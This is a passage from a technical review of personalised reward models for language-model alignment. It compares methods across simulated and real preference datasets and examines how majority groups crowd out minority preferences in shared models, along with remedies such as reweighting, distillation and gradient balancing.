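Kang's evidence comes from simulations in which the population is diverse enough to meet the condition, so it doesn't test the claim about populations that aren't. With ten users and ten hidden features, most of the loss came early in runs of 400,000 interactions. In one of the three runs, the model last recommended a wrong answer at about interaction 103,000.

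### Three datasets with different disagreements

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of how these designs use data. They tested eight methods on three datasets, two of which are synthetic. Most of the reward models started from Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023.

P-SOUPS comes from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which defines six preferences in opposing pairs: answers for an elementary school pupil or a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, and friendly or unfriendly. A language model wrote the answers with these preferences in its prompt, and GPT-4 judged which answer fitted a given preference better. The near-total disagreement between the six users therefore results from how the data was built.

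For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models answer each one, so that the answers would differ in more than quality. They simulated each user by averaging the scores of ten existing reward models with randomly drawn weights. One setting controls whether most users each resemble a single reward model or all users are close to the average.

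With 1,000 such users, the most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts. The figure was closer to 90% when the researchers instead gave a reward model written descriptions of people. Zollo and colleagues offer their users as a testing ground for algorithms, without claiming that they closely imitate real people. Dong and colleagues used eight of the reward models directly as users.

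The third dataset contains the choices of the five people who judged the most TL;DR summaries.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 real | 8 simulated |
| Samples | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% reject the majority's choice | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Users' agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

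PersonalLLM has a clear minority user, who agrees with the majority on only 33% of the pairs. P-SOUPS has no stable majority at all.

### Which methods improved with more data

The table shows accuracy for users in the training data, with the smallest and largest training sets. The existing reward model was not trained on these users. The retrieval method finds the user's three past prompts most similar to the current one and puts the user's choices for them in a language model's prompt.

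| Method | PersonalLLM, 1,000 | PersonalLLM, 100,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | P-SOUPS, 1,000 | P-SOUPS, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 62% | 62% | 65% | 65% | 51% | 51% |
| Retrieval | 50% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Pooled model | 68% | 74% | 59% | 64% | 50% | 49% |
| Identifier in the prompt | 71% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 51% | 50% |
| Separate model per user | 74% | 86% | 56% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
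| VPL | 68% | 74% | 60% | 64% | 57% | 62% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 72% | 81% | 50% | 59% | 49% | 51% |
| User embeddings | 74% | 88% | 57% | 68% | 55% | 86% |

The sample sizes appear to be per user, since 35,000 is about a fifth of the TL;DR total. If so, even the smallest training set contains far more data than most chatbot users would supply.

With the largest training sets, user embeddings beat separate models, a strong baseline, by two points on PersonalLLM and six on the other two datasets. Sharing a model can help even users with opposite tastes. For example, users who want concise answers and users who want exhaustive answers both need a model that can recognise how detailed an answer is, and differ only in whether they like detail.

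With 1,000 samples on P-SOUPS, though, user embeddings scored 55% and separate models 74%. With 10,000 samples, user embeddings led by 83% to 79%. The calculation of what sharing saves suggests the opposite, that sharing should help most when data is scarce, because it leaves out how hard the shared model is to train. The shared model probably can't fit contradictory choices until its embeddings distinguish the users, which isn't a problem for separate models. On TL;DR, where the users mostly agree, separate models did slightly worse than the pooled model at 1,000 samples.

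Two methods stayed at chance on P-SOUPS even with 50 times as much data: identifiers in the prompt, and Group Preference Optimization, in which a small network reads a user's scored examples. P-SOUPS also had the largest gap between methods, with user embeddings reaching 86% and retrieval 48%.

On TL;DR, the existing reward model reached 65% without training on any of the five people's choices, while separate models trained on 35,000 samples reached only 62%. Earlier training can therefore help more than tens of thousands of a user's own choices, at least when the user's tastes are fairly ordinary.

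### The minority user and the cost in safety

The average hides large differences between the eight PersonalLLM users. The table compares the minority user with the range for the other seven.

| Method | Minority user | Other seven users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 58–86% |
| Identifier in the prompt | 36% | 69–85% |
| VPL | 35% | 58–86% |
| User embeddings | 57% | 83–95% |
| Separate model per user | 71% | 73–89% |
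| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 46–84% |

User embeddings were the most accurate method on average but recovered only part of the minority user's preferences. Group Preference Optimization did best for this user but fell below chance for two others. VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for every user. Posterior collapse would produce this pattern, but so would a copying error in the table. One minority user is too few to show how these methods would treat minorities in general.

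Dong and colleagues use the term "personalisation tax" for the losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests mentioned earlier. Their detailed results, which also cover further training on everyone's choices, suggest that the term is inaccurate.

| Further training on | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
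| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

The pooled model wasn't personalised, yet it lost more than the separate models on every dataset. The damage seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory preferences. Personalisation reduced the damage, presumably because each separate model received consistent choices. Both kinds of model still need checking before use, since separate models trained on P-SOUPS lost ten points on safety.

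### What a new user has to supply

Dong and colleagues tested PersonalLLM with 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new user. They compared Group Preference Optimization with two simple alternatives: using the model of the most similar existing user, and training the pooled model a little further on the new user's pairs.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, no adaptation | 74% | 74% | 74% |
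| Most similar user's model | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Separate model, full data | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Group Preference Optimization came within two points of the full-data model, which had about 100,000 samples from the user, after 30 pairs and matched it after 100. The method contrasts with the simpler alternatives because it is trained on many small sets of examples and so learns how to use them. But it never learned to distinguish the users of P-SOUPS, so this result depends on new users' preferences resembling patterns in the training data.

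### Learning a starting point

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea of practising adaptation to low-rank reward models. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling, every user begins from the same weights $w_0$ on the shared rewards. A new user's weights come from one or a few gradient steps on that user's pairs:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_u(w_0),$$

where $L_u$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs and $\alpha$ is the step size. Training splits each user's pairs in two. It takes a step on 10% of them, measures the loss on the other 90%, and then adjusts $w_0$ and the shared rewards to make that second loss smaller. The starting point is thus good if one step from it predicts the user's other choices well.

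A one-dimensional version of the running example, where $w$ is the reward gap on the disputed pair and $\alpha$ is 1, shows how the starting point affects the result. If training starts from the pooled gap of 0.66 and a newcomer picks answer 2, one step brings the gap to about 0, a tie. If training starts from 0, the same choice brings the gap to −0.5, which ranks the pair correctly for group B. The best start on average across the population is about 0.7, because most newcomers belong to group A, so plain averaging favours the majority here too.

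Cai and colleagues counter this by giving more weight to users whom the adapted model still predicts badly. If $L_u$ now stands for the loss on user $u$'s second set of pairs, that user contributes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_u$$

to the objective, where $\tau$ is a threshold that half the users in the batch exceed and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes. In the example, this would pull the start towards 0. A high loss can also mean that a user chooses inconsistently, in which case the extra weight goes to noise.

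The researchers tested the method on real people's choices and used half the users only for adaptation. On TL;DR, training users supplied 100 or 150 pairs and new users supplied 50. The table shows accuracy averaged over both groups.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
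| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The paper reports relative gains of about 1.5% over the best earlier methods, based on the last row, which uses features from a newer version of the Skywork reward model. Most of the other methods use the older version. With the older features, the lead over the pooled model is 0.5 points on PRISM and about one point on TL;DR. Giving each training user 50 more pairs raised most methods' scores by less than a point.

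The starting point did matter. Fitting each user's weights independently lowered accuracy on PRISM from 64.8% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Removing the extra weight for badly predicted users lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Two shared rewards were enough, and adding more brought no clear gain.

Cai and colleagues also report that accuracy for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users rose from 35.9% to 37.9% with the learned starting point. Chance could explain much of why these figures are below 50%. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and each user had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%.

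### When a user has made only a few choices

Even eight weights are too many to estimate from two or three pairs. A generative reward model avoids this problem by taking the choices as text and interpreting them using what it has already learned about people's tastes. Zhang and colleagues trained P-GenRM with different numbers of past choices and tested it on users of Chatbot Arena. Accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The standard deviations are about two points, so the jump at three is real but the levelling-off is less certain.

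*Personalized RewardBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, has only one query per user but includes the user's earlier questions. For each query, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that deliberately missed them. The table shows accuracy on three topics for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The Skywork model received no information about the user.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
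|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, general-purpose | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Pooled model, trained on the benchmark | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

PAL, which has to fit weights for each user, did no better than chance. The two methods that take a user's record as input beat the pooled model on lifestyle and society but not on arts, and the general-purpose model matched or beat both methods on all three topics. The paper attributes the general-purpose model's success to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people want from an answer.

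## Do large groups crowd out small ones inside a shared model?

When everyone's preference pairs train the same parameters, a group with more pairs has more influence on them. In the running example, group A supplies 70% of the choices on the disputed pair and group B supplies 30%. At each training step, the pooled reward gap $\Delta$ moves in proportion to

$$\sum_g s_g\big(p_g-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

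where $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the pairs and $p_g$ is how often its members choose answer 1. At a gap of 0, group A pulls upward by 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and group B pulls downward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The gap rises until the two pulls cancel at 0.66, the pooled gap calculated earlier.

On pairs where both groups prefer the same answer, the pulls add up and group B benefits from group A's data. A model with many parameters learns from both kinds of pair at once. The gradient of a group's loss is a list of numbers describing how the loss changes with each parameter. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two groups' gradients, a small training step of size $\eta$ on group A's pairs changes group B's loss by about

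$$-\eta\, g_A^\top g_B.$$

Group B's loss falls if the gradients point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposite directions. Such a rise is interference.

### Why a personal correction can stay too small

A personalised model can give each group or user some parameters of its own, such as the deviation that Eldagla and colleagues add to a component shared across the population. The majority's preference pairs don't train these parameters directly, but a small group can still be poorly represented because developers usually penalise large deviations.

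Suppose the shared gap stays at +2 and the minority's true gap is −2.2, so its members choose answer 1 with probability 0.1. The model predicts a gap of $2+d$ for them, where $d$ is the minority's correction. If the minority supplies a share $s$ of the pairs, training chooses the $d$ that minimises

$$s\,\big[-0.1\ln\sigma(2+d)-0.9\ln\sigma(-2-d)\big]+0.01\,d^2.$$

At the minimum,

$$s\,\big(\sigma(2+d)-0.1\big)=-0.02\,d.$$

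The left side is the pull of the minority's choices, which is proportional to the minority's share. The right side is the pull of the penalty, which doesn't depend on that share. A perfect correction would be −4.2.

| Minority's share of pairs | Learned correction | Learned gap | Predicted chance of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.2 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 30% | −2.9 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 10% | −2.0 | 0.0 | 50% |
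| 5% | −1.4 | +0.6 | 65% |
| 1% | −0.4 | +1.6 | 84% |

The true chance is 10% in every row. When the minority's share is one tenth, the model scores two answers equally even though the minority clearly prefers one of them. When the share is smaller, the model ranks them in the majority's order.

Only the ratio of the minority's share to the penalty matters. A group with a one-tenth share and a penalty of $0.002\,d^2$ gets the same gap of −1.2 as a group with a one-half share and the original penalty. Collecting more data in the same proportions changes nothing unless the developer also weakens the penalty, because the formula uses the minority's share rather than its number of pairs. For simplicity, the example fixes the shared gap at +2. With two equal groups, the shared gap would itself move towards 0 and leave less to correct.

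Eldagla and colleagues' penalty avoids part of this problem. Each user has a separate deviation, and the penalty is an average over users. For a given number of users and pairs per user, a person's choices therefore carry the same weight against the penalty however rare their taste is. The majority still has more influence on the shared part.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Each training step changes a group's correction in proportion to that group's share of the data, so a small group's correction takes longer to grow.

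### Whose opinions existing reward models favour

These calculations concern the people who supply the preference pairs, and those people may not resemble the public. *Reward Model Perspectives* measured whose opinions seven open reward models favour, using data gathered mostly in the third quarter of 2024. The models received no information about users. The paper had each model score every answer option for 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys, converted the scores to probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 American demographic groups.

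How closely a model matched people depended mostly on which model it was, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

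Group size doesn't seem to explain this ranking, because people who gave their political party as "Other" were among the best matched. The measure may explain part of it, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal probabilities, which match any group whose members are divided well. Describing a group in the prompt didn't reliably help, and most models matched people better without a description.

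*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in average reward between groups in all eight leading reward models it tested, with a similar pattern in most of them. If such a difference is the same for every answer, it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

Both papers show that reward models consistently favour some groups. To test whether large groups crowd out small ones, researchers need to control who supplies the training pairs.

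### Accuracy by support rate

*PAFO*, a June 2026 paper, did this with simulated users. It compared users by support rate, which is how common a user's preference pattern is in the training data.

The first dataset was PersonalLLM, with 100 simulated users. Almost every user followed just one of the ten underlying reward models. Each user supplied 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. A pair consisted of the user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers to a prompt. A user's support rate was how often the other users agreed with that user's choices, and the 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority.

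The second dataset, DSP, contains answers to the same prompts in different styles. Of the 500 simulated users, 60% always preferred the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each the entertainment, literary and normal styles. The users in the three 5% groups together formed the minority.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
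| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (user embeddings) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

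Two of the three existing personalised methods gave the minority little or no advantage over the pooled model. Variational Preference Learning was slightly worse than the pooled model for both groups on both datasets. This would be consistent with posterior collapse, though the paper doesn't test for it. Group Preference Optimization scored only 34.0% for the PersonalLLM minority. It had been the best method for the minority user in Dong and colleagues' comparison, but it had far more data there. User embeddings helped much more, raising minority accuracy on DSP by 38 points while leaving majority accuracy almost unchanged.

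Accuracy still depended on support rate. In a straight-line fit to individual users' accuracies on PersonalLLM, a support rate 10 points lower went with an accuracy 7.7 points lower for the pooled model, 5.2 points lower for P-RLHF and 4.2 points lower for PAFO. On DSP, the corresponding differences were 6.8, 2.4 and 1.7 points.

The PersonalLLM minority had only 300 test pairs, so each accuracy measured on them has a sampling error of about 2.5 points. PAFO's 1.7-point lead over reweighting could easily be due to chance, but the gaps between user embeddings and the three weakest methods are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

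### Interference or too little data?

A shared model may have low accuracy for a minority because the majority's pairs interfere, because the minority has too few pairs to learn from, or because its choices are harder to predict. Training a model on the same minority pairs without the majority's pairs is one way to test for interference.

In a similar test, PAFO took the P-RLHF model trained on everyone's data and continued training it on the minority's pairs alone.

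| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, trained on everyone | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same model, then minority pairs only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Minority accuracy rose by 16 and 13 points without any new minority data. The existing minority pairs therefore contained enough information to predict the minority's choices once the model had learned what the groups had in common. Majority accuracy fell by 15 and 29 points, which is interference at the majority's expense.

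The gains of 16 and 13 points are probably upper limits on how much interference had harmed the minority. The specialised model also made more training passes over the minority's pairs, while the original model had made only two passes over the training data on PersonalLLM and one on DSP. Training the original model longer on everyone's pairs might have produced some of the same improvement, but the paper's comparison doesn't include a model trained that way.

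*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* provides cleaner evidence, because it changed only how often each group took part in training. The paper uses federated learning, in which users keep their preference pairs on their devices. In each round, a server sends the shared reward model to five users, who each train a copy on their pairs. The server then averages the updated copies. At the end, every user fine-tunes a personal copy.

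The researchers simulated 40 users with equal amounts of data. Each user preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones, which makes four groups. The table shows average accuracy after 200 rounds.

| Group sizes | How the server picked users | Before personal fine-tuning | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | At random | 50.4% | 93.5% |
| 15, 15, 5, 5 | At random | 61.8% | 61.8% |
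| 15, 15, 5, 5 | At least one from every group | 55.0% | 92.4% |

The last two rows use the same users and the same pairs, so a lack of minority data can't explain the 31-point difference. With equal groups, the opposing preferences largely cancelled in the shared model. On pairs that it ranked wrongly for a user, the average reward gap was only 2.3, and ten steps corrected most of these errors. With unequal groups and random picking, the average gap on such pairs was 27, and ten steps corrected only 2% of the errors.

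This interference mostly delayed learning. With 400 rounds instead of 200, the model trained with random picking reached 90.6% after ten personal steps. After 80 steps, it matched the balanced method at about 94%. The result may also depend on federated averaging. A single model trained centrally on all the pairs reached only 52% after ten personal steps, even though the groups were equal.

Groups of equal size can also interfere with each other. This interference probably explains why user embeddings needed so much data to perform as well as separate models on users with opposed preferences in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

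Having too little data can also harm a minority by itself. In the mathematics experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, separate reward models served a 1% minority worse than models with a shared layer, even though other groups could not interfere with the separate models. A small group can therefore gain from shared parameters on some pairs and lose on others, and whether it gains overall depends on how much the groups agree.

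Direct evidence of interference in personalised reward models comes from a few experiments, all with simulated users. Most of those users disagreed more sharply than real people usually do.

### Combining specialists into one model

Training a specialist on the minority's pairs works well for the minority but badly for everyone else. PAFO combines the strengths of several specialists in one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of teacher models. The method has three steps:

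1. Train a personalised model on everyone's pairs. The majority dominates this model, so it serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's pairs.
3. Start the student from one of the minority specialists and train it on everyone's pairs. For each pair, the teacher is the specialist for the group of the user who made the choice.

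If $m_T$ is the teacher's reward gap for a pair and $m_S$ is the student's, the student minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{BT}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(m_T),\sigma(m_S)\big)\big].$$

$L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the recorded choices. The cross-entropy, CE, is smallest when the student predicts the same probability as the teacher. On the disputed pair in the running example, a perfect specialist for group B gives answer 1 a 10% chance, while a single recorded choice shows only which answer one person picked. The specialist learns from all of the group's pairs, so its prediction is a less noisy target.

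The student receives a user embedding and some of the user's past choices as input, but no group label, so the developer needs group labels only for training. The experiments tested it only on users who had taken part in training.

Two variants show which parts of the method matter.

| Variant | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority specialist as the only teacher | 71.3% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
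| Start from minority specialist, no teacher | 73.7% | 89.5% | 67.4% | 77.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On PersonalLLM, most of the improvement over P-RLHF is due to starting from the minority specialist. On DSP, that starting point alone does worse than P-RLHF for both groups, so the matching teachers are essential there.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why distillation should help the groups that lag behind. The correction gets stronger as the student's prediction falls further short of the specialist's, so a badly served group gets more weight. But the proof sums over the groups without weighting them by their share of the pairs, whereas the training loss averages over all pairs, so a small group's weight is still multiplied by its share. The proof also assumes that the specialist always gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the student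 does. That can't hold on every pair, since the minority specialists were wrong on 13% to 17% of the minority's test pairs.

### Does any group lose?

PAFO is designed to make at least one group better off and no group worse off, which is called a Pareto improvement. All four of its accuracies were higher than P-RLHF's, by 4.7 and 1.8 points on PersonalLLM and by 4.8 and 0.3 points on DSP. Its majority accuracy on DSP was almost the same as the pooled model's, at 78.72% against 78.76%.

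The DSP majority had about 8,500 test pairs, which implies a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The results are therefore consistent with either no loss or a small one. They also combine two styles in the majority and three in the minority, so the average would not show whether business users lost accuracy while academic users gained. Testing the claim properly requires separate results for all five styles.

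Nor did the minority gain everything that was available. PAFO achieved 29% of the specialist's improvement over P-RLHF on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP.

Avoiding losses is a weak standard of fairness. Suppose a model has no information about the user, so it must return the same gap for everyone on the disputed pair. Moving that gap within the range −2.2 to +2.2 brings it closer to one group's preference and further from the other's. The pooled gap of 0.66 therefore already meets the standard, even though the model ranks the answers wrongly for everyone in group B. The standard is more useful for a personalised model, which can improve its predictions for both groups at once.

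### More weight for small or badly served groups

Reweighting, a much simpler remedy, makes each minority pair count more in the loss. In the example with the penalty, multiplying the weight of a one-tenth minority by 5 changes its learned gap from 0 to −1.2, the same as for a minority of one half. Multiplying it by 1.3 changes the gap only to −0.2.

In PAFO's comparison, reweighting raised both groups' accuracy on PersonalLLM relative to P-RLHF. On DSP, minority accuracy rose by 3.1 points and majority accuracy fell by 2.0. But the researchers tried only factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and chose between them partly by majority accuracy. A minority with 15% of the pairs would need a factor of 5.7 to have the same total weight as the majority. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about stronger reweighting, which might help the minority more but also hurt the majority more.

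Equal weights don't guarantee equal results, since one group's preferences may be harder to learn than another's. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed minimising the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They do this at the stage of learning from preference pairs, whereas MaxMin-RLHF protects the worst-off group only when training the chatbot. After each step, group $g$'s weight changes according to its current loss $L_g$:

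$$\alpha_g' = \frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

In the running example, the pooled model's loss is 0.48 for group A and 1.01 for group B. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1, group B's weight rises to 0.63 after one update. Without information about the user, training would end at a reward gap of 0, where both groups have a loss of 0.69, no better than a coin toss. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also put the group in the prompt, which allows a model to reach a loss of 0.33 for both groups.

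One study tested a robust method that trains chatbots directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In simulations with two groups, it compared this method with weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When the groups differed only in size, the robust method had a small advantage. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect, but the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss.

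Ramesh and colleagues also used opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-served groups and made losses more equal across groups. If the paper numbers the countries in that order, the worst-served groups at the start were Egypt, with 570 examples, and Japan, with 712, even though China had only 309. Low accuracy in this test therefore seems to come from what the language model had learned beforehand rather than from larger groups crowding out smaller ones.

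The method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn, and it can lower average performance. Like Meta Reward Modeling, it can also give extra weight to noise when a group's choices are inconsistent.

Developers can instead concentrate on the pairs that set a group apart. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of a general reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM. The table shows average accuracy on all of a country's test pairs and on those where its participants disagreed with the general model.

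| Pairs used for fine-tuning | All test pairs | Pairs with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | – |
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs with disagreement | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Mainly pairs with disagreement, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs raised overall accuracy but left the model wrong on nearly three-quarters of the disagreements. This fine-tuning used no other country's pairs, so the general model's existing preferences and the country's more conventional choices must have outweighed the distinctive ones. Some disagreements are also one-off mistakes or individual quirks, which no country model should reproduce.

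The weighting in the last row gives a pair less influence the more strongly the general model prefers the rejected answer. Oh and colleagues reason that a choice against a strong consensus is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. The rule would also suppress a group's most distinctive preferences, even if all its members shared them.

### Balancing the gradients

Another set of remedies changes the training step itself when the groups' gradients conflict. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes three of these methods. MGDA looks for the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length, which gives a step that improves every group whenever such a step exists. CAGrad stays close to the average gradient but chooses the direction that most helps the group with the least improvement. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that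 opposes another group's gradient:

$$g_A' = g_A-\frac{g_A^\top g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B \qquad\text{if } g_A^\top g_B<0.$$

Suppose a model has one parameter for correctness and one for style. Group A's pairs produce a step of (1, 4), and group B's pairs produce a step of (1, −1). The average step is (1, 1.5), which increases group B's loss because it moves style too far in group A's direction. PCGrad changes the two steps to (2.5, 2.5) and about (1.18, −0.29), with an average of (1.84, 1.10). This step reduces both groups' loss because it puts more weight on correctness, where the groups agree.

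If the model has only one reward gap for everyone on the disputed pair, no step can help both groups. Their gradients are exactly opposed, so PCGrad removes both. Gradient balancing can protect the preferences that groups share, but it can't replace information about the user.

PCGrad would also have no effect on the minority correction in the example with the penalty. The majority's pairs don't train that correction, so there is no opposing gradient to remove, and the problem is that the minority's gradient is too weak. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found a similar problem in a model that both interprets and produces images. The two tasks' gradients were almost at right angles but differed in size, so PCGrad had almost no effect. Developers should therefore check both the direction and the size of the groups' gradients before choosing a remedy.

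*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) corrects differences in how strongly each group influences a chatbot's training. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard method gives a group whose answers pass half the time a training signal 1.7 times as strong as one whose answers pass 10% or 90% of the time. The paper's method instead scales each answer's reward using the past average and spread of rewards for its own group.

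*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) points out that CAGrad may also overcorrect, shifting training towards an objective the user considers unimportant. It therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. If the objectives represented groups of people, caps based on population share would restore the majority's advantage, so the developer would have to choose the caps on some other basis.

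A developer can also prevent some conflicts by training only compatible users together. In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) used a small model that adjusts a chatbot's answers, with 20 examples per user. They grouped users by the goal that the current model met least well, such as helpfulness or honesty, then trained a shared starting point for each group. In a preliminary test with 15 users, the combined score for three goals was 0.820 when training started from a collaboratively trained model and 0.728 when each user's model was trained alone.

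That comparison shows that sharing helps, but not that each group needs its own starting point. In the federated experiment with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, models trained separately for the four true groups reached 91.5% after ten personal steps. The single shared model with balanced sampling reached 92.4%.

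## Do the gains hold for real people's preferences?

Personalised reward models often beat pooled ones by 10 points or more on simulated users. On real people's choices between chatbot answers, most studies find a gain of a point or two, and several find none.

### Why researchers simulate users

Few datasets contain enough choices from each person to train and test a personal reward model. Simulated users can judge any number of answer pairs, including the same pairs as other users, and researchers know exactly what each simulated user prefers. Simulated users can also judge answers written after training. Bose and colleagues point out that existing datasets of real people's choices don't allow this, because researchers can't go back to the participants with new answers.

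The biggest difference between simulated users and people is consistency. Many simulated users always choose the answer with the higher simulated reward, so a perfect model would score 100%. Eldagla and colleagues also left out pairs on which their simulated users were nearly indifferent. A real person whose rewards for two answers differ by 1 still picks the lower-reward answer 27% of the time, so even a model that knew those rewards exactly would predict only 73% of such choices.

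Inconsistent choices also reveal less about the person who makes them. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and their members follow their group's preference 90% of the time on pairs the groups disagree on. Placing a new user in the right group with 95% confidence then takes two or three choices on average, compared with about 37 if members follow the preference only 60% of the time.

Even a model that has learned nothing about users can score well in a badly designed simulation. If each simulated user judges only answers written to suit or offend that user's taste, a pooled model can succeed by detecting which answers a language model wrote to please someone. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all their simulated users judge answers from the same set.

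### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM records the choices of about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person started five or six conversations with various chatbots, with an emphasis on values and controversial topics, and rated the competing answers from 1 to 100. Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs, so four answers to one message can produce six pairs. In Ryan and colleagues' filtered version, the median user had 22 pairs from only five conversations. These pairs contain less information than 22 separate choices would, because many share an answer.

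Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries, who also compared chatbot answers in conversations. Some of them supplied far more data than anyone in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues used only the English part, where 941 people had at least 100 usable pairs. For their main tests, they took 200 people with at least 50 pairs each and a median of 225.

Some results labelled "PRISM", including those for the low-rank method PReF, come from simulated choices. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined PReF's code and data and counted 90,450 training judgements, all made by GPT-4o-mini. They obtained about 27,000 training pairs from the real PRISM conversations.

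### Personal weights that added nothing

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues applied their low-rank method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to both datasets. The method combines a shared part with a personal deviation for each user. They used frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and held out whole conversation turns for testing. The table shows accuracy on Community Alignment.

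| Model | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Skywork reward model | – | 64.0% |
| LoRe, corrected code | 99.5% | 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 72.5% | 67% |

LoRe memorised the training pairs and did worse on new ones than the reward model that supplied its features. Reward Basis Decomposition gained three points, but none of the gain came from the personal deviations. Setting them all to zero changed held-out accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

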